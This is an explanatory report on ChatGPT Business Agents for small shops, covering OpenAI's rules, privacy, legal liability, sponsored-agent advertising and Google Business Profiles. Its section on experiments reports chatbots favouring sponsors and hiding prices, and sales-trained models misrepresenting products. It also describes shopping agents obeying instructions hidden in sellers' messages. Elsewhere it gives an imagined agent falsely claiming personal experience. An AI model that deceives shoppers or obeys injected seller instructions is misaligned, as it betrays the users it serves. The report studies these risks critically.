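Measuring whether an agent increases sales is harder. Suppose 8% of the people who chat with Cedar Trail's agent buy something, compared with 4% of those who click straight through from ChatGPT. The agent may have persuaded some of them, but, as with Walmart's checkout figures, the two groups may have differed in how ready they were to buy. If OpenAI lets a business withdraw its agent and publish it again, the owner could choose at random which weeks to run it, then compare total sales to visitors from ChatGPT in the weeks with and without it. A small shop might need many months to get a clear result.

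### What an agent can't handle yet

喻 reported that a Business Agent can't handle purchases, bookings or order lookups for now. The lack of order lookups may surprise shoppers, because they often ask a shop's customer service where their parcel is.

Finding a parcel requires different data from answering the hiker's question about jackets. The Scree's waterproof rating is the same for everyone who asks, but to find a parcel, the agent would have to know who the customer is, confirm that the order is hers, and look it up in the shop's order system or the courier's. Product and policy information doesn't include these customer and order details.

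The same distinction applies to other questions. The agent should be able to say how long refunds take, but not whether the hiker's refund has gone through. For an online service, it could explain how to cancel a subscription but presumably couldn't cancel it for the customer.

A company that wants to offer these things inside ChatGPT currently needs an app, like OpenTable's or Walmart's. An app can do more than a Business Agent but takes more work to build, possibly more than a shop of Cedar Trail's size can manage.

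Agents may be able to take payments later. Constantin reports that OpenAI is working on agent payments with Visa. OpenAI's rules already require a user's explicit approval for any purchase, which suggests the company expects that agents might handle purchases.

Until then, the owner should give the agent the address of her order-tracking page and the shop's support email, and write a guideline to share both whenever someone asks about an order. A customer with a late parcel would still have to leave the chat, but would know where to go.

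## What a Business Agent may say and share, and who is responsible for its errors

If Cedar Trail's agent promises the hiker 60 days to return a jacket when the shop allows only 30, the shop will probably have to deal with the consequences. The owner wrote the agent's guidelines, but an AI model generated the promise in a chat the owner can't read. OpenAI has rules against misleading shoppers but has explained little about how it enforces them.

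### OpenAI's rules for agents

OpenAI's *Terms & policies* index lists a Business agents policy that covers how agents interact with users. According to Constantin's launch-day summary, an agent must tell users that it is an AI, give accurate prices, avoid pressure tactics, and get a user's explicit approval for purchases and for sharing personal data.

**Saying that it is an AI.** ChatGPT can mostly do this through the label on the chat, whatever the agent writes. But suppose Cedar Trail's owner names her agent Emma and tells it to talk like a member of staff. The hiker asks whether Emma has worn the Ridge jacket, and it replies that it wore one for a wet week in Oregon. That reply would mislead the hiker even if the chat were labeled "AI". OpenAI could catch some of these cases by asking every new agent a few personal questions before the owner can publish it.

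A program could check an agent's prices against the shop's product feed, but if the feed is out of date, an agent that still quotes a $139 sale price after the sale has ended would pass. Checking against the live product page would catch this mistake, and would also work for shops that have no feed. It is unclear whether a price that leaves out a $12 delivery charge counts as "accurate", or whether OpenAI makes any allowance for a feed that is a few hours behind.

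**The rule against pressure tactics** is the hardest to check because it depends on judgement. "Only two left in green" is useful if it is true, and a program can check it against the stock figures. It is harder for a program to decide whether mentioning the end of the sale for the third time counts as pressure.

OpenAI could use simulated shoppers to test agents through chats and have people review the results, but a small number of chats could easily miss occasional violations, as could the owner's own tests.

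The safest way to require a user's approval for purchases and for sharing personal data is to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, check for it. The software could show the hiker the item, the price and any personal data about to leave ChatGPT, and send nothing until she pressed a button. If OpenAI instead lets the agent interpret her messages, the agent might treat "sounds good" as permission to share her email address.

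The part of the rule about purchases has little effect for now because agents can't take orders. The part about personal data could matter sooner, since OpenAI's terms already allow agents to connect to outside services.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply to all its products and add broader limits. The current version took effect on 20 November, ten days after the beta opened. It bans fraud, impersonation, manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, so OpenAI could act against a dishonest agent even if its prices were correct.

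These policies matter most to online services. A business can't offer an AI tool that gives people tailored advice requiring a license unless a suitably licensed professional is involved. An insurance broker's agent could presumably explain what a deductible is, but telling a customer which policy to buy might break the rule. The agent can't claim professional credentials either, so Emma can't present itself as a qualified broker.

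### How OpenAI enforces the rules

OpenAI describes enforcement only in general terms. It says in its usage policies that it monitors how people use its products, that anyone who breaks the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and that people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated three days after the launch, cover agents more directly. Users can report through a ChatGPT feature any agent that violates the usage policies, and OpenAI can remove any agent at any time, for any reason, without prior notice. OpenAI does not say in either document how often it checks agents, whether it tests them before publication, or how many wrong prices it would tolerate.

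Users will probably report some kinds of violation much more often than others. The hiker will notice if the agent quotes $139 and the website charges $165, but she is unlikely to notice, and therefore to report, that the agent never mentioned a cheaper jacket that would have suited her trip.

The owner can't easily find violations either, because she sees only overall trends. Only OpenAI could compare thousands of an agent's chats. To do so, it would have to examine conversations that shoppers may consider private, though a program could do most of the work without a person reading them.

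### What happens to the hiker's messages

Suppose the hiker tells Cedar Trail's agent that she is recovering from knee surgery and asks for a light jacket. Schwartz quotes a notice that Juozas Kaziukėnas saw in ChatGPT, which says the business "can't see your chats or your personal info", so the owner shouldn't learn about the surgery.

The usage trends she does receive could range from the number of chats to a list of common subjects. The list would reveal more, although OpenAI's reporting thresholds may hide the rarest ones.

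The notice is about the business, but OpenAI runs the chat, so it has to process the hiker's messages. It presumably stores them too, though it is unclear for how long. Since 2023 OpenAI has had a setting that lets people stop it from using their ordinary ChatGPT conversations to train its models. That setting may well cover agent chats, but the hiker shouldn't assume it does before she mentions her knee.

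#### Ads and memory

Search Engine Land reported, in its coverage of a revised privacy policy, that OpenAI may use the context of a chat and a user's past interactions with ads to personalise ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but no conversations, personal details or memories.

That policy covers ChatGPT in general, and it is unclear whether OpenAI treats chats with Business Agents the same way. If it does, the hiker might tell Cedar Trail's agent about her surgery and later see an ad for a knee brace. The brace company wouldn't know why she saw it. The ad might also come from one of Cedar Trail's competitors, and then the chat with the shop's own agent would have helped a competitor find a customer.

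A similar question is whether ChatGPT remembers what the hiker told the agent. If it does, it could take her knee into account the next time she asks about hiking gear. It might also remember that she liked Cedar Trail and recommend the shop more readily, so the agent could influence ChatGPT's later answers. OpenAI displays the two chats separately, but that doesn't mean it stores them separately.

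Memory could also help the agent at the hiker's expense. Suppose she told ChatGPT that she could spend up to $200 on a jacket. An agent with access to that memory could steer her towards the $169 Scree, even if she would have been happy with the $139 Ridge. A human salesperson wouldn't normally know a customer's upper limit, so it is important for OpenAI to settle publicly whether agents can access such memories.

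#### Connections to outside services

OpenAI says in its service terms that Business Agents may let users interact with Actions, which are connections to outside websites or services. When someone uses an Action, ChatGPT may send the service relevant parts of their content, along with information such as their country and state. The service handles this data under its own terms, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for what happens to it.

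This could make the notice about private chats misleading. If Cedar Trail connected its agent to a delivery calculator on its own server, the calculator might receive the hiker's postcode and the name of the jacket. The shop still couldn't open her chat, but it would have some of the information from it. The rule on explicit approval should protect her here if the approval screen lists exactly what ChatGPT is about to send.

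There is no sign that agents are using Actions yet. OpenAI's terms may simply allow for features it plans to add.

#### What a click reveals

The hiker gives Cedar Trail much more information when she follows a link to its website. The table shows what the shop and OpenAI would typically learn if she used no Actions.

| Information | Cedar Trail | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages to the agent | No | Yes |
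| That she followed a link | Usually, if her browser or the link identifies ChatGPT | Yes |
| Her device and approximate location | Yes, from her visit | Yes, from her use of ChatGPT |
| Which other pages she views on the site | Yes | Not normally |
| Her name and address | If she orders or signs in | Her account details, if she is signed in |
| What she buys | Yes | Only if the shop reports it |

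The last row depends on whether the shop uses OpenAI's "Conversion Tools", which have separate terms. In advertising, that phrase usually means software that reports sales to the company that showed the ad, so a shop that uses them may tell OpenAI what a customer did after clicking.

The link itself could also reveal part of the chat. Suppose Cedar Trail's owner writes a guideline that sends people with injuries to one web address for her walking-pole page and everyone else to another. Every visit to the first address would then indicate an injury, and if the visitor placed an order, the owner would learn who was injured without reading any messages.

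This would probably violate OpenAI's ban on profiling people or collecting their sensitive information without permission. A discount code that the agent gives only to certain shoppers would work the same way. OpenAI could prevent much of this by removing tracking tags from links, but it is unclear whether it does. Shops also have a legitimate use for a single tag that counts visitors from the agent.

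### Experiments with assistants that favour a seller

The hiker may give Emma's advice too much weight even if they know Emma is an AI. Nobody appears to have tested this with Business Agents, but several experiments have used AI systems with similar conflicts of interest.

In the most relevant study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked about 2,000 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to what chance would produce. Among those whose assistant tried to persuade them, 61.2% did.

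Most participants didn't notice the persuasion, and labelling the books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce its effect. A label on an agent's chat may therefore not protect shoppers much either. The comparison isn't exact, because the hiker deliberately opened a chat with a shop and may expect a sales pitch. People may also think harder about a $169 jacket than about an e-book.

A guideline to favour Cedar Trail's most profitable jackets could produce the same kind of bias, and OpenAI's rules might not prevent it. The agent could recommend the Scree every time and still quote the right price, identify itself as an AI and never mention a deadline.

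A second study suggests that many models would comply. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in situations where one answer would benefit the company running them and another would benefit the user. Most of the models favoured the company in many of these situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in unfavourable comparisons 24% of the time.

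These are striking results from particular models, not averages, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times. It is unclear which model Business Agents use or whether OpenAI has trained it to resist this kind of instruction.

An owner might also make her agent less honest without meaning to. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, using feedback from simulated customers about which pitches they preferred. In one result, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in pitches that misrepresented the product, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

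Something similar could happen slowly at Cedar Trail. If the owner rewrites her guidelines every month and keeps whichever version sells the most, she may end up choosing guidelines that lead the agent to exaggerate. Adding "always be honest" may not prevent this. Each time she changes the guidelines, she can check the agent's answers against the product pages as well as comparing sales.

The buyer may eventually be an AI too, since OpenAI now offers agents that shop on a user's behalf. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than having a better product did. Some models also sent their customers' money to businesses that hid instructions in their messages.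 OpenAI's four rules for Business Agents, as Constantin summarises them, don't specifically address hidden instructions, though the general ban on deceit would cover them.

### The Air Canada case

The best-known ruling on a business chatbot's mistake is Canadian. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the refund.

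Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

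In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 dollars in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The Air Canada case closely resembles the example of Cedar Trail's 60-day promise. A link to the correct returns policy might not protect the shop, just as the link in the chatbot's answer didn't protect Air Canada. But a Canadian small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind American courts. Air Canada's chatbot was also on the airline's own website, while Cedar Trail's agent is inside ChatGPT, so the shop could try to blame OpenAI.

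### What American law requires

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the business meant to deceive. A false waterproof rating from an agent could therefore be deceptive even if the owner had entered the right one.

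The hiker can't sue under this law herself, and the FTC is unlikely to investigate the sale of one jacket. State consumer protection laws generally let shoppers sue, although the details vary.

Some states also have rules about chatbots:

- California bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A business that discloses the bot is not liable under this law.
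- Utah requires a business to disclose that it uses generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. A business also can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that the AI made the statement.
- Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires a clear notice if a reasonable consumer could mistake a business's chatbot for a person.

ChatGPT's label should help a shop comply with all three disclosure rules, as long as the agent doesn't contradict the label. Complying with them doesn't excuse a wrong answer. Utah's rule on defences most directly addresses the argument Air Canada tried.

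The hiker may also have a claim under ordinary sales law. In almost every state, a seller's factual statement about a product can become a warranty if it is part of the basis for the sale, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". If the agent says the Scree has a 20,000 mm waterproof rating and the real figure is 10,000 mm, the hiker could argue that Cedar Trail broke its warranty. "You'll love this jacket" wouldn't count because it is only sales talk.

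Cedar Trail might have defences. Its checkout page may show the correct rating, or include terms that override anything the agent told the hiker earlier. A court would then have to decide whether she reasonably relied on the agent. No American court appears to have ruled on a Business Agent yet, so it is hard to predict how much it would matter where the chat took place.

### How OpenAI's terms divide the responsibility

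OpenAI tells users in its service terms that businesses and other users create these agents, unless it identifies itself as the builder, and that the agents may rely on content OpenAI doesn't control. It advises people to use only agents they "know and trust". This advice is hard to follow for a shopper who has just discovered a shop through ChatGPT, and the blue check doesn't guarantee that the agent's answers are correct.

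The terms for custom GPTs, the personalised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, are stricter on the builder. As between the builder and OpenAI, the builder is "solely responsible" for the material in the GPT and for any output based on it. This clause names only GPTs, although the same section of the terms also mentions Business Agents. Companies that use Business Hub must follow the separate Businesses in ChatGPT Terms, so an owner can check there for her obligations before she publishes an agent.

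OpenAI also provides beta services "as-is". It doesn't promise that they will be free of errors, and it excludes them from any indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or losses). If the owner correctly enters a 30-day returns policy, but the agent tells a customer 60 days and the shop loses the resulting claim, she probably can't make OpenAI reimburse her.

These terms govern OpenAI's relationship with its users and business customers, so they don't give Cedar Trail a defence against the hiker. If a shopper sued OpenAI instead, the company might argue that it was only hosting another business's content. Federal law gives websites broad protection for content that other people provide, but courts have not settled how far this covers text that a company's own AI model generates.

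A dispute could also depend on who has evidence. The hiker can presumably reopen her chat and take a screenshot of the 60-day promise, but the owner has no copy to compare it with, so she can't easily show that the screenshot is fake or leaves out a later correction. The owner can at least keep dated copies of her guidelines, policies and test chats, which would show what she had told the agent and how it had answered in tests. For a $139 jacket, accepting the return may cost her less than disputing it.

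## How the free profile connects to paid advertising

Cedar Trail's owner can wait for ChatGPT to mention her shop, or she can buy an ad that opens the same Business Agent. According to OpenAI's launch post, which Rijo quotes, companies can pay to sponsor an agent so that their ChatGPT ads lead to it instead of a website. OpenAI also says that paying won't make ChatGPT recommend the shop more often. Nobody appears to have published a test of that promise, and the best sales data on ChatGPT's ads predates the ones that open an agent.

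### Two routes to one agent

On the unpaid route, ChatGPT names Cedar Trail in an answer, and our hiker opens the shop's profile and presses "Start chat". On the paid route, OpenAI places Cedar Trail's ad below an answer that may not mention the shop. If she clicks the ad, she can start a chat with the agent.

OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and, for users with personalisation switched on, to signals from their wider use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The owner sets a budget, but according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, the company's system decides when each ad appears.

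| | From the profile | From an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ChatGPT mentions the shop and the user opens its profile | OpenAI's ad system picks the shop's ad and the user clicks it |
| Who can see it | Probably users on any plan | Adults on the free and Go plans |
| Label | On the chat | On the ad and on the chat |
| Cost | Free so far | The shop pays for views or clicks |
| Reporting | Mentions, profile views, website clicks, topics and overall agent use | Views, clicks, spending, click rate, average costs and sales, if the shop tracks them |
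| Users' conversations | Hidden from the shop | Hidden from the shop |

Advertisers get better reporting than businesses with only a free profile. Mediaweek's *OpenAI launches quickstart guide for Ads Manager Beta* lists click-through rate among the figures advertisers receive, and Business Hub doesn't provide that rate for unpaid answers. Advertisers can also connect their sales data. An owner may therefore find it easier to tell whether ChatGPT brings her customers through ads than through unpaid answers.

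Some shops that can have an agent may not be able to sponsor it. OpenAI's *Support & Resources* index for advertisers still refers to "early access" for Sponsored Agents. It is unclear whether an ad that opens an agent costs more than one that opens a website.

### Rules that apply only to ads

OpenAI keeps ads out of some conversations in which ChatGPT can still recommend a shop. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar ads from conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief or serious money problems, among other subjects. A passing reference to one of these subjects doesn't necessarily rule out ads. If the hiker spends most of a chat discussing her knee surgery, OpenAI may show no ads, but ChatGPT could still suggest a light jacket from Cedar Trail.

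The product rules for shopping features and ads also differ. OpenAI excludes health supplements from its shopping features but may accept ads for supplements that major retailers widely sell. A vitamin shop might therefore be able to advertise products it can't list. OpenAI bans ads for dating apps and requires insurance brokers to get its approval before advertising.

Since September, the policies have also let OpenAI decline ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position". OpenAI could use this rule to reject a rival's ads, but the rule doesn't cover what ChatGPT recommends.

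Other parts of these rules are hard to apply to agents. OpenAI reviews an ad's text, images and landing page before the ad can run, and rejects landing pages that its systems can't evaluate. A web page is much the same for every visitor, but an agent writes a new answer each time. The policies don't explain how OpenAI reviews agents. The policies also ban ads that imitate ChatGPT so closely that users think the ads are part of it. A Sponsored Agent opens as a chat inside ChatGPT, so users rely heavily on the label to tell that it's an ad.

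### From a test to a product

OpenAI had hinted at something like this before it sold any ads. Digiday reported that OpenAI's announcement of its ad plans mentioned experiences that go beyond static messages and links. Smartly, an advertising technology firm that works with OpenAI, already offered ads on Meta's platforms that opened a chat with a shopping agent, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*.

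At the end of July, Juozas Kaziukėnas found an "Agent" campaign type in Ads Manager, the tool companies use to buy ChatGPT ads. According to his description, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*, OpenAI would copy information from the advertiser's website to build a profile, and the advertiser would then add instructions, product feeds and connections to live data. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* adds that the agent could present forms to collect sales leads and appeared to use the same technology as custom GPTs.

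This is close to the agent builder OpenAI later put in Business Hub. Outsiders saw the paid version first, so the agents may have started as an advertising product.

OpenAI announced the test on 16 September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the participants only as select advertisers in the United States. OpenAI's announcement also named Shopify and HubSpot, which makes customer relationship management software, as technology partners whose customers could manage ChatGPT ads from their software. We can't tell from this who was testing the agents.

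Eight weeks later, OpenAI let businesses build an agent for free and decide afterwards whether to sponsor it. This gives OpenAI potential advertisers who have already done most of the setup.

### How large the ad business is

ChatGPT's ads are less than a year old, and the published figures date quickly:

- On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in the United States.
- In early May it opened Ads Manager to US businesses. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported goals of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.
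- By 17 August ads had reached nine markets. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* covers the next expansion.
- On 31 August OpenAI announced a $1 billion annual run rate, tens of thousands of advertisers and availability in over 40 countries, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).
- On 10 November Constantin put the number of advertisers at 100,000.

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a $1 billion run rate is about $83 million a month. OpenAI had not earned $1 billion from ads by August. Even if it had earned at that rate every day since February, the total would have been about $560 million. From there, it would have needed about $485 million a month to reach $2.5 billion by the end of December, almost six times the August rate.

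The Keyword reported in its coverage of the first expansion abroad that the price of 1,000 ad views had fallen from $60 to between $15 and $40, depending on the category. Lower prices help explain how smaller businesses could join, but OpenAI now has to show more ads to earn the same revenue.

### OpenAI's promise and the reasons to doubt it

OpenAI told Digiday that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business, according to Constantin. In August, OpenAI had made a broader promise that advertising "does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides".

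The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI needs more money from its free users. *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, a working paper by marketing and online commerce researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, examines the gap between what these users bring in and what they cost. According to the summary in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026), ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while running the model for that user costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user.

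Moving ads into the answers would be an obvious way to get more from each one. Before ChatGPT had any ads, *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) warned that commercial factors could influence personalised answers. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned and criticised the company in a New York Times essay. Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (2026) cites her essay among the ethical objections to the ads.

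OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its promise. If people stop trusting ChatGPT's recommendations, they may switch to a competitor, and OpenAI would lose both the users and their ad views. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reports that OpenAI's advertising executives consistently put the user's experience ahead of advertisers' returns. Those priorities could change as OpenAI's revenue targets rise, so it is worth checking periodically whether the company is still keeping its promise.

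### Whether users would notice

Shoppers probably couldn't detect a breach by themselves. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a version of ChatGPT that subtly worked relevant ads into its answers. The researchers built it mainly by changing the model's instructions, and it could promote even obscure brands that the model had not seen. A company that runs its own chatbot could do the same with little effort.

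The e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro is better evidence of what people notice, since most participants missed the assistant's attempts to persuade them.

ChatGPT's ads should be easier to spot because they appear below the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that, as of May, AI companies' official documentation usually described clearly labelled sponsored units. But an ad that opens an agent takes the user from a labelled card into a persuasive conversation, which makes it more like the e-book assistant. Nobody seems to have tested how many users remember, several questions later, that they arrived through an ad.

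### A test that could detect a breach

Comparing shops that advertise with shops that don't isn't enough to show whether advertising leads ChatGPT to recommend a shop more often. Advertisers are often larger and better known, so ChatGPT would probably recommend them more often anyway. They may also have better product data.

*Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a useful way to measure recommendations. It selects five to eight competing retailers in each category and 50 to 100 products at a range of prices, then compares the retailers' visibility in AI assistants. The paper leaves a controlled experiment for later. A test of OpenAI's promise could add one by deciding at random who pays:

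1. Recruit 40 US shops that have published agents but never bought ChatGPT ads. Each shop finishes its profile and product feed before the test and then leaves them alone.
2. Put the shops in 20 pairs that sell similar goods, and toss a coin to choose which shop in each pair sponsors its agent for eight weeks.
3. Before and during those weeks, ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions on its website, without naming any shop. Use fresh accounts with memory switched off, and never click an ad.
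4. Have someone who doesn't know which shops are paying count the recommendations in the answers, ignoring the ads underneath.
5. Compare how much the count changed for the shops that paid and for those that didn't.

Half of the accounts should be on the Plus plan, which has no ads, so that nobody can mistake an ad for a recommendation. The other half should be free accounts, in case OpenAI favours advertisers only where it shows ads.

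If payment raises the share of answers in which ChatGPT recommends the shops from 30% to 33%, the test would need about 3,800 answers for each group during the campaign to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This figure assumes that every answer is independent, but answers about the same shop tend to be similar, so the test would need more. Adding shops would help more than repeating questions.

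The ads themselves might cost little. If each of the 20 paying shops bought 500 clicks at $1.72 each, a price one advertiser is known to have paid, they would spend $17,200 in total.

Business Hub's mention counts would be easier to collect but less reliable for this purpose. Someone who sees Cedar Trail's ad might later ask ChatGPT about the shop by name, which would raise its mentions without any favouritism.

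A clear rise for the paying shops would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise. Finding no rise would rule out a large effect for small advertisers, but OpenAI could still be favouring companies that spend millions.

### What ChatGPT's ads have earned

Kaiser and Schulze's paper, dated October 2026 and publicised in early November, is the most detailed study of whether the ads work. In US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue on average, 64% less than the $2.45 from a Google search ad visit. According to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% for Google's.

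The advertising results come from 387 websites, of which 102 had complete revenue data. Of those 102, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. Many of them may have had few visitors, which weakens this figure as evidence against the ads. At a purchase rate of 0.37%, a shop with 100 visits would have a 69% chance of no sales. Even at Google's rate, the chance would be 31%.

The researchers also estimated that each dollar of advertising returned $0.52 in sales from ChatGPT and $3.40 from Google. This comparison is weaker than the one based on revenue per visit because it depends on a ChatGPT click price of $1.72, taken from the largest publicly known account. Southern (2026) also treats the per-dollar figure as an estimate in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's return.

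OpenAI gave a far more favourable example in August, citing an online retailer that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. But OpenAI chose the example, and the average return across advertisers could still be poor.

The study has other limits. People weren't randomly assigned to Google or ChatGPT, and someone who types "buy waterproof jacket" into Google may be readier to buy than someone still asking ChatGPT what to look for. Also, if a person clicks a ChatGPT ad and comes back to buy a week later through another route, the sale may be credited to that route.

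Most importantly for Business Hub, the data ended on 22 August, before the Sponsored Agents test. It covers ads that sent people to websites. An agent might persuade more people to buy by answering their questions first, or it might lose some before they buy.

The improvement would have to be large for a shop like Cedar Trail. Suppose it makes $50 on each jacket before advertising costs. At $1.72 a click, the shop would break even if 3.4% of the people who click bought a jacket, which is about nine times the average in the study. Smartly says its chat ads produce five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads. That is a vendor's claim about another platform, and even a fivefold improvement would leave Cedar Trail losing money at this price.

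#### Ads and unpaid visits

The same researchers asked whether ads reduced the free visits that ChatGPT sends to shops. They used a larger group of 1,898 online shops, with nearly ten billion visits between June 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and the European Union got them only after the study's data ended, so the researchers could use EU traffic as a comparison.

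To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose ChatGPT's ratio of unpaid shop visits to Google's rises 10% in Australia after ads begin there, and 17% in the EU over the same weeks. Australia's ratio is then about 6% lower than if it had grown as fast as the EU's. The researchers' actual estimate was a drop of 6% to 8%, and the people who still came bought at the same rate as before.

This drop isn't evidence that ChatGPT favours advertisers, because it could recommend the same shops as before while some users click the ad instead or use ChatGPT less. A small shop would also struggle to see the effect in its own figures, since 8% is only about two clicks for a business that gets 24 in 28 days.

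#### Shopify's order figures

Shopify reported on 3 November that orders from AI searches had risen 3.3-fold, which is better evidence that people buy things after asking an AI system. Shopify did not disclose the starting figure, so AI could still account for a very small share of sales. If one order in 1,000 had come from AI searches before, a 3.3-fold rise would bring the share to about one in 300.

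Shopify's figure doesn't separate ads from unpaid recommendations, so it isn't evidence that ads work either. Schulze says ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations perform "substantially better than its paid ads", so orders from AI can grow quickly even while most advertisers lose money. The rise in advertisers, from tens of thousands to 100,000 in ten weeks, shows that many businesses want to try the ads, but it will take longer to see how many keep paying.

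This is a good reason for Cedar Trail's owner to start with the free route. She can publish the agent, use a single tracking tag to see how many of its visitors buy, and work out what a click would be worth to her. If 2% of them buy a jacket that earns her $50, she can pay up to $1 a click without losing money, provided that visitors from ads are as likely to buy.

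## How ChatGPT profiles compare with Google Business Profiles

The free route in ChatGPT looks a lot like one Google has offered local businesses since 2005. A Google Business Profile is a free listing in Google Search and Google Maps that a business can claim and correct. The two are so similar that the local-search analyst Sterling (2026), in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, nicknamed OpenAI's version "ChatGBP". But if Cedar Trail sells only online, its owner can't have a Google Business Profile, because Google reserves them for businesses that meet customers in person.

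### How a Google Business Profile works

Google often has a profile of a business before the owner claims it. *Explaining Google Business Profile* (Rijo, 2026) lists web pages, licensed data and users' contributions among Google's sources. The owner searches for the business, claims the profile or creates one, and then verifies it.

To qualify for a Google Business Profile, a business must see customers in person during its stated hours, although Google makes a few exceptions, such as cash machines and delivery-only food services. A shop or restaurant shows its address and needs a permanent sign there. A business that travels to its customers hides its address and lists up to 20 areas where it works, which shouldn't extend much beyond two hours' drive from its base.

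Google chooses how each business must verify, and the owner can't switch to another method. The method may be a phone call, a text, an email, a live video call, a postcard with a code or a recorded video. For a recorded video, Google's *Verify your business with a video recording* requires the owner to film live on a phone, in one take of at least 30 seconds, and show where the business is, that it exists and that the person filming helps to run it. A café owner could film the street sign and the name over the door, then open the till.

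Google's video verifies a place, whereas OpenAI's checks mostly verify a person and the accounts they control. Google tells owners to keep ID numbers and other people's faces out of the video, while OpenAI's identity check may require an ID and a picture of the owner's face. OpenAI could hardly have used Google's method for online shops, which have no shopfront to film.

After verification, the owner can correct the opening hours, add photos, post offers and reply to reviews. Customers can add photos too. Google ranks local results by how well a business fits the search, how far away it is, and its prominence, which depends partly on links and the number of reviews. Reviews therefore affect whether people find a business as well as what they think of it.

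Owners can't pay for a better position in these results, but they can buy ads beside them. Rijo cites figures from the consultant Joy Hawkins showing that ads appeared in the map results for under 3% of tracked mobile searches in early November 2025 and about 22% by January 2026. A business could lose customers to an ad above it even if its free ranking didn't change.

Google's performance report counts views, searches, calls, bookings, requests for directions, website clicks and messages. Since June 2026, owners have also been able to import seven of the profile's figures into Google Analytics and compare them with visits to their websites.

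### Business Home and Google's AI tools

Google is also testing a single dashboard for owners called Business Home. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Business Profiles New Business Home* on 22 October that he had received access and that Google seemed to have been adding businesses over the previous couple of months. The beta combines a company's Business Profile with its YouTube channel, its ads and Merchant Center, the service retailers use to send Google their product data. It has screens for reviews, posts, locations and performance, and a "Creative lab" for making content.

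It also includes Google's AI assistant, Ask Advisor, which helps the owner. Unlike OpenAI's Business Agent, Ask Advisor doesn't talk to customers.

Owners can get similar help from Gemini, Google's general AI assistant. Google announced in *Save time and grow your business with new Gemini tools* that owners could connect their profiles to it and ask questions such as "how did my business do this month?" Gemini can answer using the profile's reviews, customer questions and performance data, and can make changes such as updating the opening hours.

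In August, Google excluded Britain and the European Economic Area from this service, as well as anyone who managed more than one verified profile. By 6 November, Google's help page no longer listed the regional limits, according to *Google Gemini Business Profile Tools Are Coming To Workspace* (Southern, 2026), and Google was preparing to offer the tools to Workspace accounts, which companies pay for.

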